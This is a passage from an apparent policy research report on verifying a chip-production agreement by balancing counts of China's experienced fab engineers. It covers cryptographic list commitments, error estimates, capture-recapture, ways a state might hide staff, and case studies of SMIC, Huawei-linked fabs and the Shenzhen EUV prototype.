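A complete list of a country's fab engineers would be useful to anyone who wanted to recruit or blackmail them. A rival chipmaker or an American intelligence officer would want SMIC's list, for example. The engineers also have reason to keep their addresses and medical leave private. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and recommend technologies that protect it.

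One such method lets a company commit to its list of employees without showing it. The company combines each employee's name, identity number and job with a long random number, and puts the result through a hash function, which turns it into a string of characters that is impractical to reverse. It gives the inspectors 6,000 numbered strings. They pick 59, and the company reveals those records with their random numbers. The inspectors recompute the strings to check that the records haven't changed. They learn 59 names, about 1 percent of the list, and the company can't swap the other records.

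The random number is essential. A Chinese identity number consists mostly of a district code, a date of birth and a three-digit sequence, so there are only about 50 billion plausible ones for people of working age. Without the random number, a computer that tried a billion a second could hash them all in under a minute and identify everyone whose name it had on file.

But because each record has its own random number, an engineer who appears on two fabs' lists produces two different strings, and nobody can see the duplicate. A technique called private set intersection can find it. Each company turns every identity number into a large number h and raises it to a secret power, a for one company and b for the other. They swap the results, shuffle them, and raise them again to their own power. Since

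(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

a person on both lists produces the same final number, while the rest look random. (The companies do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that nobody can work backwards.) The inspectors learn that, say, 40 people appear on both lists, and can ask the companies to identify those 40. The same method could compare a fab's list with a machine maker's or a dispatch agency's.

A government that controls both companies could remove the duplicates before the comparison or submit a false list. Inspectors can make this harder by having the companies use the lists they committed to earlier and by checking a sample of the inputs. Inspectors would still need to meet some of the engineers, because an engineer who works at a secret fab and appears on only one declared list produces no match.

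## Computing the unexplained gap and its error

Once inspectors have checked the declared staff, the verifier has a figure for every term in the balance and can calculate the unexplained gap by subtraction. A worked example for China at the end of 2026 can use published data for much of the experienced pool, but China hasn't declared its fabs to anyone, so the example's figures for declared staff and other known employers are invented.

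### A better starting figure for the pool

The central estimate of 35,000 experienced engineers at the end of 2021 is based on the assumption that chip manufacturing and packaging employed equal numbers of people. An industry association report, quoted in an article on Tsinghua University's website, counted 199,600 people in design, 181,200 in manufacturing, and 160,200 in packaging and testing in 2020. For 2021, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES cites a talent white paper's figure of 221,000 design staff. Subtracting this from CCID's total of 570,700 for the end of that year leaves 349,700 people in manufacturing, packaging and testing. At the 2020 proportions, about 186,000 of them worked in manufacturing, a tenth more than the figure used in the central estimate. With the other steps unchanged, the estimate of experienced engineers rises to about 39,000.

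So one better figure for one input has added 4,000 engineers, 16 times as many as the smaller hidden fab needs.

The other steps are still mostly guesses, each with a low and a high case. If the true value has a 90 percent chance of lying between the two, σ is the difference between them divided by 3.29.

| Step | Central | Low to high | σ, as a share of the central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in manufacturing | 186,000 | 167,000–205,000 | 6% |
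| Share who are engineers | 33% | 25–50% | 23% |
| Share of those in process, equipment or yield work | 70% | 60–80% | 9% |
| Share of those with enough experience | 75% | 60–90% | 12% |
| Addition for former fab engineers | 20% | 10–30% | 5% |

When independent figures are multiplied together, their percentage errors combine in roughly the same way as errors in a sum:

√(6² + 23² + 9² + 12² + 5²) ≈ 28.5 percent

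That is about 11,100 engineers. Most of it comes from the assumed share of staff who are engineers. The high case of 50 percent is probably close to the maximum, since DIGITIMES reports that engineers make up only 55 percent of staff even at Chinese design companies.

### The worked balance

| Line | Low | Central | High | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pool, end of 2021 | 21,000 | 39,000 | 57,000 | 11,100 | CCID's headcount and the steps above |
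| Newly experienced, 2022–26 | 6,200 | 12,400 | 18,600 | 3,800 | Graduate figures from JW Insights and Simon; share entering fabs guessed |
| Arrivals from abroad, 2022–26 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | Guess |
| Losses, 2022–26 | 2,200 | 6,200 | 10,000 | 2,400 | Guess of 1 to 5 percent a year |
| Pool, end of 2026 | 26,500 | 46,200 | 65,900 | 12,000 | Sum of the lines above |
| Experienced engineers at declared fabs | 36,000 | 37,000 | 38,000 | 600 | Invented |
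| In other known work, or retired | 5,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 1,800 | Invented |
| Unexplained gap | −18,700 | 1,200 | 21,100 | 12,100 | Pool minus the two lines above |

The invented figures assume that China has declared all its fabs, yet they produce a central gap of 1,200, which would be enough to staff almost five of the smaller hidden fabs. That gap is only a tenth of σ, so it could easily have come out at minus 5,000.

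The figure for newly experienced engineers is less certain than its range suggests. Yuan reports that Chinese universities produce fewer than 30,000 chip graduates a year, while other JW Insights figures put the number at about 200,000, presumably because one count covers specialised degrees and the other covers any related degree. If 30,000 graduates joined the industry in both 2022 and 2023, instead of the model's 35,000, the pool would have 800 fewer engineers. DIGITIMES also describes a wave of layoffs in 2023 and far fewer openings for people without experience. If fabs hired half as many graduates that year as the model assumes, the 2026 figure would fall by another 1,400 engineers. Fabs may have cut hiring by less than that, since the same article reports that they were still short of people while design jobs were filling up.

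Engineers at other known employers are hard to count because some of these employers barely appear in public records. SemiAnalysis describes a network of new fabs around Huawei that covers logic, memory, packaging and optics, but nobody seems to have published a headcount for it. If China declared these fabs, their engineers would move into the declared line. Otherwise, a verifier would have to estimate their number from outside.

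### Errors that move together

The σ of 12,100 assumes that an error in one line has no connection with an error in another. For two figures A and B that the verifier adds together, the full rule is

σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It ranges from −1, when they always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.

The errors in the starting pool and in the number of newly experienced engineers are probably correlated, but it is hard to say whether the correlation is positive or negative. If surveyors overlook small fabs, they miss some of the engineers working there and some of the graduates who join them, so both estimates are too low. If fabs hired more beginners before 2021 than the model assumes, the estimate of the starting pool is too high and that of newly experienced engineers is too low, so the errors partly cancel.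 A correlation of 0.5 would raise the σ of the gap to 13,800, and one of −0.5 would lower it to 10,300.

People who leave fabs for design companies belong in both the pool and the line for other known work. During 2021 and 2022, according to DIGITIMES, chip startups offered such high salaries that process engineers took design jobs. An employer survey would list an etch engineer who made that move under design, so the pool count could miss her. If the verifier then finds her at the startup and subtracts her, the gap is one too small. A thousand such errors would shrink the gap enough to hide four of the smaller fabs. The phone maker Oppo has since closed its chip design subsidiary, Zeku, and the staff dispersed, so some of these engineers have probably moved again.

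Using the same definition of experience for the pool and the staff lists reduces the error in the gap. Suppose the definition is too strict and leaves out 5 percent of the people who could do the job. If the verifier applies it to both, it leaves out about 2,300 people from the pool and 2,250 from the staff lists it subtracts, so the gap barely changes. If the verifier uses one definition for the pool and lets each fab choose its own for the staff lists, the whole error could end up in the gap.

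### Why repeating the count doesn't remove a bias

A verifier could repeat the count every year and average the results, but this would reduce random errors, not bias. Suppose each count has a random error of 1,000 engineers and is also 3,000 too low because surveyors always miss the same companies. The typical error of one count is √(1,000² + 3,000²), or about 3,160. Averaging ten annual counts cuts the random part to about 320 but leaves the bias at 3,000, so the total error is about 3,020, less than 5 percent lower than for a single count.

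Comparing the gap from one year to the next is more useful, because a constant bias cancels when the verifier subtracts last year's gap from this year's. A sudden rise could then mean that people have moved somewhere new. The random errors of both counts remain, and combined they are about 1.4 times the error of a single count. The bias also has to be the same number of people each year, which it won't be if surveyors miss the same percentage of a growing industry. And a secret fab that opened before the first count never causes a rise, because its staff were missing from the start.

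### The 610-person limit

A verifier can reliably detect a loss only if it is at least about 3.3σ. Under this rule, the smallest hidden workforce that a verifier could reliably detect with the worked balance is about 39,800 experienced engineers, which is more than the 37,000 at all of China's declared fabs.

To detect 2,000, the verifier would need

σ ≤ 2,000 / 3.29 ≈ 610 people

If it compared two yearly counts instead, the random error in each would have to be below about 430.

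An error of 610 is 3 percent of a pool of 20,000, but only 0.3 percent of a pool of 200,000, which is roughly the number of people in Chinese chip manufacturing. A careful survey might get within 3 percent, but the existing counts of China's chip workers are far less accurate than 0.3 percent. For 2020, the JW Insights figures that 依然 reports imply 520,000 people at work, while the white paper gives 541,000. The difference of 21,000 is 34 times the 610 limit.

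### Which specialties are narrow enough

A narrow specialty is therefore easier to balance than a whole industry if the number of hidden people stays the same, but that number is usually smaller in a narrow specialty. If a hidden fab has 250 experienced engineers and an eighth of them work on lithography, the verifier is looking for about 31 lithography engineers. The national pool of lithography engineers is also an eighth of the total, so the verifier needs the same percentage accuracy as in a count of all engineers.

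If a specialty has p people and the hidden fab needs h of them, the largest tolerable error, as a share of the specialty, is h / (3.29p). Narrowing the count to one specialty therefore helps only when the fab needs an unusually large share of the people in it.

| Group in China | People | Needed by the smaller hidden fab | Share of the group | Largest tolerable σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in chip manufacturing | 186,000 | 800 | 0.4% | 243 people (0.13%) |
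| Experienced pool | 46,200 | 250 | 0.5% | 76 people (0.16%) |
| Experienced lithography engineers | 5,800 | 31 | 0.5% | 9 people (0.16%) |
| Experienced engineers with 8 or more years in fabs | 15,000 | 150 | 1% | 46 people (0.3%) |
| Engineers who have worked on 7 nm | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 30 people (1.5%) |

The figures for lithography, for engineers with eight years of experience, and for the staff a hidden fab would take from each group are assumptions. A secret fab can't easily call for outside help, so it would probably want more senior people than an ordinary one. China Daily, citing a report by the recruitment company Career International, describes a shortage of chip engineers with at least seven or eight years of experience. But even if 60 percent of the hidden engineers had eight years of experience, the verifier would need a count accurate to 0.3 percent.

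Experience at 7 nm is the only filter in the table that helps much. The present estimate of the number of engineers with that experience runs from 1,000 to 3,000, which corresponds to a σ of about 600, and the verifier needs a σ of 30. A survey is unlikely to reduce σ that far, but a list of 2,000 names might, because inspectors can look for the people on it one at a time.

Some specialist groups are even smaller, such as the former ASML engineers who built China's prototype EUV machine. ASML has personnel records for everyone it has employed, so with its help a verifier could list nearly all the possible members of such a team. But counting a small specialty is useful only if the hidden fab needs it, and a fab that makes 7 nm chips with older lithography machines doesn't need people who can build an EUV machine.

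### From totals to a register

Listing people instead of estimating totals would require each state to keep a register of its experienced fab engineers. Each entry would need a job history, a current employer and an identity number to distinguish people with the same name. Fabs, machine makers, research institutes and universities would have to report on the same date, so that nobody who changes jobs is counted twice or missed.

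The parties would also have to agree on who belongs on the register. China's national standard for integrated-circuit engineers could be a starting point if it had separate codes for fab work and circuit design. Shenzhen already assesses chip specialists individually. Under its 2024 list of scarce chip jobs, the city judges people mainly by pay, along with their education or work history, and takes the past 12 months of income tax records as proof of pay. A national register would extend that kind of check to people who aren't applying for anything, including retired engineers, who would have little reason to cooperate.

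With a register, the verifier can count the pool by name instead of estimating it by multiplying uncertain shares. If the register lists 46,200 people, the verifier crosses off each person inspectors have found at a declared fab or elsewhere. The remaining names are the gap, and the verifier can investigate each one.

Inspectors will be unable to find some honest people. If that share is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, they should expect roughly 230 to 690 unresolved names even without any cheating. Uncertainty about the true rate gives a σ of (690 − 230) / 3.29, or about 140, and chance variation adds very little. The smallest hidden workforce a verifier could reliably detect falls from 39,800 to about 470.

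For a register of 2,000 engineers with 7 nm experience, the same rates give 10 to 30 unresolved names. Chance matters more in a small group, so σ is about 7.5 and the limit is 25 people.

Both limits apply only to people on the register. If the first version missed 2 percent of the country's experienced engineers, about 900 people would never have been on it, and the state could staff three hidden fabs with them without creating any unresolved names.

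### Estimating how many people are on no list

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many people a register has missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, tag them, put them back, and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next catch. With people, two lists take the place of the two catches.

Suppose employers' records contain 12,000 engineers in some specialty, and a search of patents and professional profiles finds 9,000. The two lists share 5,400 names. So the employers' records contain 60 percent of the people in the search. If they also contain 60 percent of everyone in the specialty, the total is

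N = (12,000 × 9,000) / 5,400 = 20,000

Together, the two lists contain 15,600 different people, which leaves 4,400 on neither. If the method's assumptions hold, σ is only about 130. A verifier could then detect about 420 hidden engineers, provided the balance has no other errors.

*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives the standard assumptions. The population mustn't change between the lists, the compiler must be able to match each person's records, and everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (2017) adds that the two samples should be independent.

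Several of these assumptions would fail for Chinese engineers. If spelling differences caused the verifier to miss one in ten real matches, the overlap would fall to 4,860 and the estimate would rise to about 22,200, counting 2,200 people who don't exist. Unequal chances of being found would instead make the estimate too low. A well-known process engineer is likely to appear in a large company's records and on patents, while someone who repairs etchers at a small plant may appear in neither. In the example, the search found 45 percent of the people in the employers' records. If it were only half as likely to find people missing from those records, the 3,600 people found only by the search would represent 16,000 people instead of 8,000, and the real total would be 28,000.

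*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) covers how to give a fair range of error when the lists aren't independent. With three or more lists, a statistician can also model some of the links between them, which is known as multiple-systems estimation. Neither method can find a group that has no chance of appearing on any list.

That is the situation of a secret fab's staff if the state has deleted their records. Suppose it takes 500 typical engineers from the specialty of 20,000 and erases them from both lists. About 300 were in the employers' records, 225 in the search and 135 in both. The estimate becomes

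N = (11,700 × 8,775) / 5,265 = 19,500

The estimate has dropped by exactly 500, so the missing engineers never enter the pool and leave no gap in the balance. The overlap is still 60 percent, and nothing in the figures looks wrong. If the state had erased them only from the employers' records, the overlap would have fallen in proportion and the estimate would have stayed at 20,000. The count should therefore use at least one list that the state cannot alter, such as a foreign machine maker's records of whom it has trained.

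Engineers' memories of former colleagues are another source that a state can't easily alter. *One-step Estimation* proposes estimating the size of a hidden population by asking its members about others they know. Each member reports a coded version of each acquaintance's phone number and a few personal details, which lets researchers match the reports without learning names. Inspectors could ask engineers at declared fabs about people they used to work with, and look for anyone whom many of them remember but who is on no current list. The method did well in simulations, which are weaker evidence than a field test. It would also miss a group recruited entirely from one closed military institute, and engineers might be afraid to answer.

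### How capture-recapture has done elsewhere

Statisticians have used capture-recapture to estimate the numbers of drug users, victims of modern slavery and people killed in wars. The accuracy of these estimates is hard to judge because nobody knows the true numbers. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) is part of a long debate about how much to trust such estimates.

Peru is a discouraging example. In 2003 its Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict, almost three times as many as appeared on the lists. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the commission's data with different assumptions and estimated about 48,000.

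The US Census Bureau has a better check. After a census, it surveys a sample of areas again and matches the two sets of records to estimate how many people the census missed. Birth and death records imply that there are more adult Black men than this method finds, because the survey also misses many of the men the census missed. The bureau can correct for some of this using the expected ratio of men to women, but a verifier has no equivalent ratio for chip engineers.

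It could at least test the method at SMIC by estimating the number of engineers there from two other lists and comparing the estimate with the company's staff records. Epidemiologists have run similar tests on disease registers. A close match at SMIC would show that the lists work for ordinary staff at a large company, but engineers whom a state was hiding might be much harder to find.

### The smallest fab each balance could detect

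Inspectors with access to staff lists could improve the balance even without a register. They could measure the shares of engineers, specialties and experienced staff at declared fabs instead of guessing them, and use personnel records to count new arrivals. The σ of the gap would be about 3,900 if this left errors of 6 percent in the national manufacturing headcount, 5 percent in the allowance for former engineers and 2 percent in the measured shares, and roughly halved the errors in the yearly flows.

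The central staffing formula converts the number of experienced engineers into production capacity. A single fab needs about 240 experienced engineers before it makes anything, and 12 more for each thousand wafers a month of capacity.

| Version of the balance | σ (people) | Smallest hidden workforce it could reliably detect | Capacity of a single fab that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources only | 12,100 | 39,800 | 3.2 million wafers a month, about seven times SMIC's |
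| National totals, with access to staff lists | 3,900 | 12,800 | 1 million, more than twice SMIC's |
| A count that meets the 610-person limit | 610 | 2,000 | 144,000 |
| Register of all experienced engineers | 142 | 470 | 19,000 |
| Register of engineers with 7 nm experience | 7.5 | 25 from the register | Any fab that takes at least 25 of them |

The fabs in the first two rows are larger than any real fab, so they are better read as about 160 and 50 of the smaller hidden fabs. Chinese inspectors would have the same difficulty with the United States. Even if they could estimate its pool of 27,000 engineers to within 10 percent and knew everything else exactly, they could reliably detect hidden engineers only if there were at least about 8,900.

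A register of all experienced engineers comes much closer, but 19,000 wafers a month would still supply almost 3 million H100e a year. The chance of an alarm is about 55 percent for the smaller fab with 250 engineers, and about 94 percent during its start-up peak, when it might need 455.

The 7 nm register would easily reveal the smaller fab if 100 of the fab's engineers came from that group. A state could avoid detection by taking fewer than 25 engineers from the group and filling the other posts from its 28 nm lines, but then few of the fab's engineers would have seen its process working.

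## How hidden staff could fit inside the error

A national count based only on public sources is so rough that it could miss the staff of every fab in China, so a state would hardly need to hide anyone. With a register of named engineers, the verifier could reliably detect about 470 missing people. The state would then have to keep its engineers off the register or have an innocent explanation for where they are.

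### Seven ways to hide engineers

The sizes in this table are illustrative. Most of them take a figure from the worked balance for China and assume that the state can distort it by a few percent. For comparison, the smaller hidden fab needs 250 experienced engineers, or about 455 while it starts up, and the larger one needs 320.

| How the state hides them | Assumption | Engineers covered | Smaller fabs they could staff |
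|---|---|---|---|
| Overstaffing declared fabs | 5% of the 37,000 engineers there are spare | 1,850 | 7.4 |
| Recording fab engineers as designers or researchers | They make up 0.5% of the 221,000 design staff | 1,100 | 4.4 |
| Setting people aside before the first declaration | 2% of the pool of 46,200 | 920 | 3.7 |
| Using military institutes outside the count | Ten institutes with 50 to 100 engineers each | 750 | 3.0 |
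| Using part-time staff and retirees | 1,000 engineers working two days a week, and a tenth of 2,300 retirees | 630 (full-time equivalent) | 2.5 |
| Training extra graduates | 100 more a year for five years, of whom four in five stay | 400 | 1.6 |
| Retraining engineers from older processes | All but 25 of the smaller fab's engineers | 225 | 0.9 |

Every row except the last could supply enough engineers to staff the smaller fab on its own. Adding the rows together would overstate how many engineers a state could hide, because they overlap. An engineer whom the state sets aside early might also have a false job title.

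### Before the first declaration

The first declaration is probably the hardest to check, because inspectors have no earlier one to compare it with. Suppose the talks last two years. In the first year, the state picks 250 engineers, has them resign, giving ordinary reasons such as a sick parent, and deletes them from company records. They aren't on the register when it opens, so every later count adds up without them.

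Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Because the material changes with age at a known rate, the IAEA could analyse samples from the plant and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors can't date engineers' work this way, but engineers do leave traces in other people's records.

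A negotiator should therefore ask each state to list everyone who has worked as a fab engineer since some date well before the talks, perhaps 2018, including those who have left. Inspectors can test the list with names from records that the state doesn't control, such as foreign patents and machine makers' training courses. If the list omitted 250 of 46,200 engineers, checking 550 names from those records would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omitted engineer.

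That calculation assumes the missing engineers are as likely as anyone else to appear in the outside records. A careful state would hide people who had never filed a patent or taken a foreign course. Honest companies will also forget to list people, so one missing name wouldn't prove much. The agreement could give both sides six months to correct their lists without penalty, which should clear up many innocent omissions before inspectors ask about the rest.

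### Spare staff, part-timers and retirees

In theory, overstaffing the declared fab could hide the most people. Inspectors can find employees who exist only on the payroll with a surprise headcount, so the spare engineers have to be real people who turn up at the declared fab most of the time. A fab that needs 1,000 engineers but employs 1,050 can always have 50 at a secret site without losing output. If all the engineers take turns, each is away for one month in every 21, which looks much like a holiday or a training course.

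But then all 1,050 know about the secret site, and any of them might talk. The state could instead tell only 100 people and have them alternate monthly between the two sites. Those 100 would be absent from the declared factory for half the year, which inspectors could see in the logs of who changed which recipe. So the state can't easily keep both the number of people who know and the number of suspicious absences low.

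Besides checks on staffing ratios and absences, the agreement has to allow visits at short notice. American officials can't currently make such visits to check where chipmaking machines in China have ended up. The US House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a letter from members of Congress saying that these visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by Chinese security staff. If headcounts involved similar delays, a fab would have plenty of time to bring everyone back.

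Engineers from declared fabs could work part-time at a hidden one, which wouldn't require spare staff. But they would have to live near both sites, and the declared fabs would lose some of their work unless they also worked weekends. Inspectors could detect this from shift rosters and machine logs if they could see several months of them.

Retired engineers are easier to hide, since nobody expects them to be at work. Chiang Shang-yi is a well-known example of one who went back. The South China Morning Post reports that he ran research and development at TSMC for nine years, retired in 2006, and became vice-chairman of SMIC in December 2020, at age 74. Less famous and more recently retired engineers would suit a hidden fab better, but China probably doesn't have many, because most of its large fabs opened after 2000. The 2,300 in the table is a guess, set at 5 percent of the pool. Inspectors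 could ask to meet a random sample of retired engineers at home and ask about any who are never there.

### False titles and new skills

China has so many chip designers and researchers that a few hundred fab engineers could go unnoticed among them. Huawei, for example, has 207,000 employees, more than half of them in research and development, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*. The smaller hidden fab's 250 engineers would equal about a quarter of one percent of Huawei's research and development staff.

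To limit this, the register should follow a person's career rather than her current title. An engineer who once ran etchers at SMIC would stay on it after Huawei hired her as a "researcher". This wouldn't cover someone who joined Huawei from university and learned to run etchers there, so inspectors would also need to interview a sample of research staff about their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. A negotiator might also ask for polygraph tests. The same paper notes that the CIA and NSA require them for all their staff, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening.

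Retraining helps a state evade the register of engineers with 7 nm experience. The state could take only 24 people from that register and fill the smaller fab's other 226 posts with staff retrained from older production lines.

Those 226 people would still have to learn the process somewhere. If China's 7 nm lines have about 700 experienced engineers and could take 35 trainees at a time (5 percent of their staff) for six months each, they would train about 70 people a year. Preparing 226 would take more than three years. Under the agreement, the smaller register could list everyone, including visitors and trainees, who spends more than a few weeks on a 7 nm line. The state could instead train people inside the secret fab, but this would be slower and ruin more wafers.

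Training extra graduates would be an even slower way to staff a secret fab. In the model of the Chinese pool, about 3,500 graduates a year start in the three fab jobs. Another 100 would be an increase of 3 percent, too small for a graduate survey to detect. The first of them would be experienced after three years and the last after seven. If the register listed only experienced people, the state could move the graduates to the secret fab a month before they qualified. Fabs should therefore register graduates on their first day of work. Graduates who go straight to a secret fab would escape this check, but the fab would need experienced engineers to teach them.

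### Military institutes

The estimate of 750 engineers at military institutes is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. These engineers are used to secrecy, which would make them useful to a hidden fab, but many are familiar with small production lines that make specialised chips and would need retraining to produce AI processors.

Neither government is likely to hand over a full list of these engineers, so a negotiator could ask for less. Each institute could commit to a sealed list that hides the names, accept a ceiling on the number of experienced fab engineers, and let inspectors confirm the size of its cleanroom. If the ceiling were 750 and inspectors could verify it to within 10 percent, about 75 engineers could still go uncounted. If inspectors had no access, all 750 would be unaccounted for, and the negotiator would have to decide whether the agreement was still worth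 having.

A state would probably combine several of these methods. Taking 50 people from each of five sources would staff the smaller fab, and inspectors would struggle to find 50 people in any one source. They would need to check about 2,800 outside names, instead of 550, to have the same chance of finding one of 50 engineers missing from the first declaration. But fab managers, personnel departments, pension offices and generals would then all have to cooperate and keep quiet for years.

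### What real cases can test

China has run at least three large chip projects that outsiders learned about late or only in part. SMIC made 7 nm chips for Huawei, several fabs worked with Huawei under other names, and a laboratory in Shenzhen built a prototype EUV machine.

China had no duty to declare any of the three projects, and no inspectors had the right to see their staff lists or walk through their buildings. The people who ran them were trying to avoid export controls and keep secrets from competitors, so they may have been less careful with staff records than a state that was breaking a treaty. All three were also discovered, and we couldn't study a project that had stayed hidden. So the cases can show what ordinary staff data revealed at the time, but not what share of secret fabs a balance would detect or how often it would wrongly flag an honest state.

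### SMIC's 7 nm chips

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7 nm-class process. This surprised many people in Washington, although news about SMIC's staff had shown for years that the company was working on such a process.

Liang Mong-song joined SMIC in 2017 and brought 200 engineers from Samsung, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. In December 2020 he threatened to resign over Chiang's appointment, and he wrote in his letter that SMIC had moved from a 28 nm process to a 7 nm one during his time there. An article that the brokerage uSMART reposted that month quotes Chiang as saying that SMIC had reached 14 nm, N+1 and N+2. N+2 is SMIC's name for the process it later used for Huawei.

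Other staff news suggested the opposite. Wccftech ran a headline predicting that Liang's departure would gut SMIC's work on advanced chips, but he stayed. In July 2021 SMIC did lose Wu, a research vice-president who ran its work on FinFETs, the type of transistor that 7 nm chips use. Caixin Global (2021) quotes a source who said people saw him as Liang's right-hand man. An analyst who followed only news of departures could reasonably have concluded that the 7 nm programme was in trouble.

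Headcounts would not have revealed that SMIC was bringing its most advanced process into volume production. SMIC had 2,335 research staff in 2020, or 13.5 percent of its workforce, according to Global Times' *SMIC announces resignation of core technical personnel*. At the end of 2024 it had 2,330. It brought the process into production between those dates without expanding its research department because researchers who had finished one process could move on to the next. SMIC's total workforce grew from about 17,300 to 19,260, but the company was also adding capacity for simpler chips.

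SMIC's financial reports had also become less informative. In October 2022, DIGITIMES wrote that they no longer gave any indication of the company's actual performance.

A workforce balance wouldn't have flagged any of this. The engineers who made Huawei's chips worked at known sites of SMIC, a known company, so subtracting them from the national pool would have left no gap. The surprise in 2023 was what they were making, which the balance doesn't measure. Inspectors inside the fab could have identified the manufacturing process from its recipes and machine logs.

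Outsiders learned about SMIC's 7 nm technology from the chips. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found it in a bitcoin-mining chip in 2022 and examined the Mate 60 Pro's processor the year after. TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* explains that this kind of analysis shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but can't identify the machines that made it. A verifier might never get to examine a chip from a secret fab, since the state could keep all the fab's chips in its own data centres.

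Chiang's career also shows how news about staff can cause a false alarm. In 2019 he became chief executive of Wuhan Hongxin, a planned fab with more than 100 billion yuan of announced investment. By 2020 work on its buildings had stopped, and new staff were having trouble starting their jobs. The fab never opened, but someone who inferred its existence from its hiring would have counted it.

### Fabs linked to Huawei

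When reports first appeared that Huawei might build a fab, Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Huawei and SMIC to Reportedly Build Chip Fab* pointed out that Huawei would need experienced staff and that nobody knew where it would find them. Nikkei Asia later gave part of the answer, citing several industry managers who said that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the American machine makers Applied Materials and KLA, and sent them to help its partners across China.

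The fabs carry other companies' names. In 2023 Bloomberg reported on a Semiconductor Industry Association presentation that described a hidden network of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* puts the number at five, including the memory maker SwaySure and two companies in Shenzhen, Pensun and PXW. In May 2025 DIGITIMES, citing South Korean media, put it at seven companies with 11 fabs. Part of the increase may come from new construction, and part may come from a looser definition of what Huawei controls, since the higher figure includes indirect control. Wccftech, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that SiCarrier and SwaySure will run a new site in Shenzhen and that Huawei won't operate it directly.

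The network has no published headcounts, so the central staffing formula is the best guide to its size. At a minimum of about 240 experienced engineers per fab, 11 fabs would need at least 2,640. If China had left all of them undeclared, the gap would probably not have shown up in a balance built on national totals, even with access to staff lists. It would have shown up easily in a register, unless the state had kept these people off it or given them false titles.

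The companies did leave traces in ordinary records, since they were registered under their own names and advertised jobs. Some of their senior staff were well known in the industry. DIGITIMES reports that Japanese and Taiwanese veterans drew up SwaySure's plans for memory chips. An analyst could therefore have found many of the engineers without knowing that their employers were connected to Huawei. That connection wouldn't matter much for a balance under an agreement, because inspectors would want to visit every fab, whoever owned it.

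Huawei's own engineers are a bigger problem. A few hundred people on loan to other companies' fabs could still be on Huawei's payroll, probably as researchers, so a verifier who counted by employer would count them at Huawei instead of at the fabs where they work. A small number of them can also make a large difference. One Huawei team spent two years helping SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao that had made only simpler chips. In that time SiEn built two more plants and began test production at 14 nm, according to Nikkei Asia, and it hopes to reach 7 nm. This is good evidence that a small group of experts can teach newer processes to engineers who have worked on older ones.

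Analysts mapped the network mainly from purchases, company ownership and satellite images. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also found that Pengjin, a company that could still import almost any machine, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was under American restrictions. They suspect the two companies share equipment, though satellite images can't show that. Staff could just as easily move between the buildings, and inspectors who checked badges at only one of them wouldn't notice.

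New fabs have continued to appear. In 2026 the House Select Committee cited a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7 nm line at its Shanghai fab. The committee worries that the fab could have all the machines it needs before the United States and its allies agree to restrict it. Here too, the building and the company were already known, and the new information was about the process.

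### The Shenzhen lithography machine

The people who built the EUV prototype in Shenzhen took much more care to hide who they were. The original report, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. The Chinese government didn't respond to Reuters' questions. The details about staff are therefore plausible but hard to confirm.

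According to Reuters, one former ASML engineer received a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. At work, he recognised old colleagues who were also using false names, and his employers told him to call them by those names. Many of the team had recently retired from ASML. About 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt parts of lithography machines while a camera filmed each person's desk. Staff on Huawei's chip teams often slept at work, couldn't go home during the week, and didn't know what the other teams were doing.

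The machine was finished in early 2025 and could produce extreme-ultraviolet light, but it hadn't made a working chip by the time of the report. The government's target for that was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Public records had shown that China was recruiting for this kind of work. Government documents from 2019 onwards listed signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan for chip experts abroad. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Lin Nan, who had run light-source technology at ASML, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A verifier who tracked former ASML staff by name would have found him quickly.

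But these clues didn't reveal that a machine existed. In April 2025, after the prototype was running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. CSIS noticed that SiCarrier was hiring aggressively from foreign companies, yet its *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls EUV machines "firmly out of reach". That may still be accurate for machines that can produce chips in volume, which a prototype can't.

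The workforce balance would almost certainly have missed the project, mainly because it counts process, equipment and yield engineers in production fabs, not engineers who design lithography machines. Most of the former ASML staff would never have been in the pool, and neither would the 100 graduates. Reuters says the wider effort involves thousands of engineers, but they work for companies and state institutes that a verifier would list as known employers.

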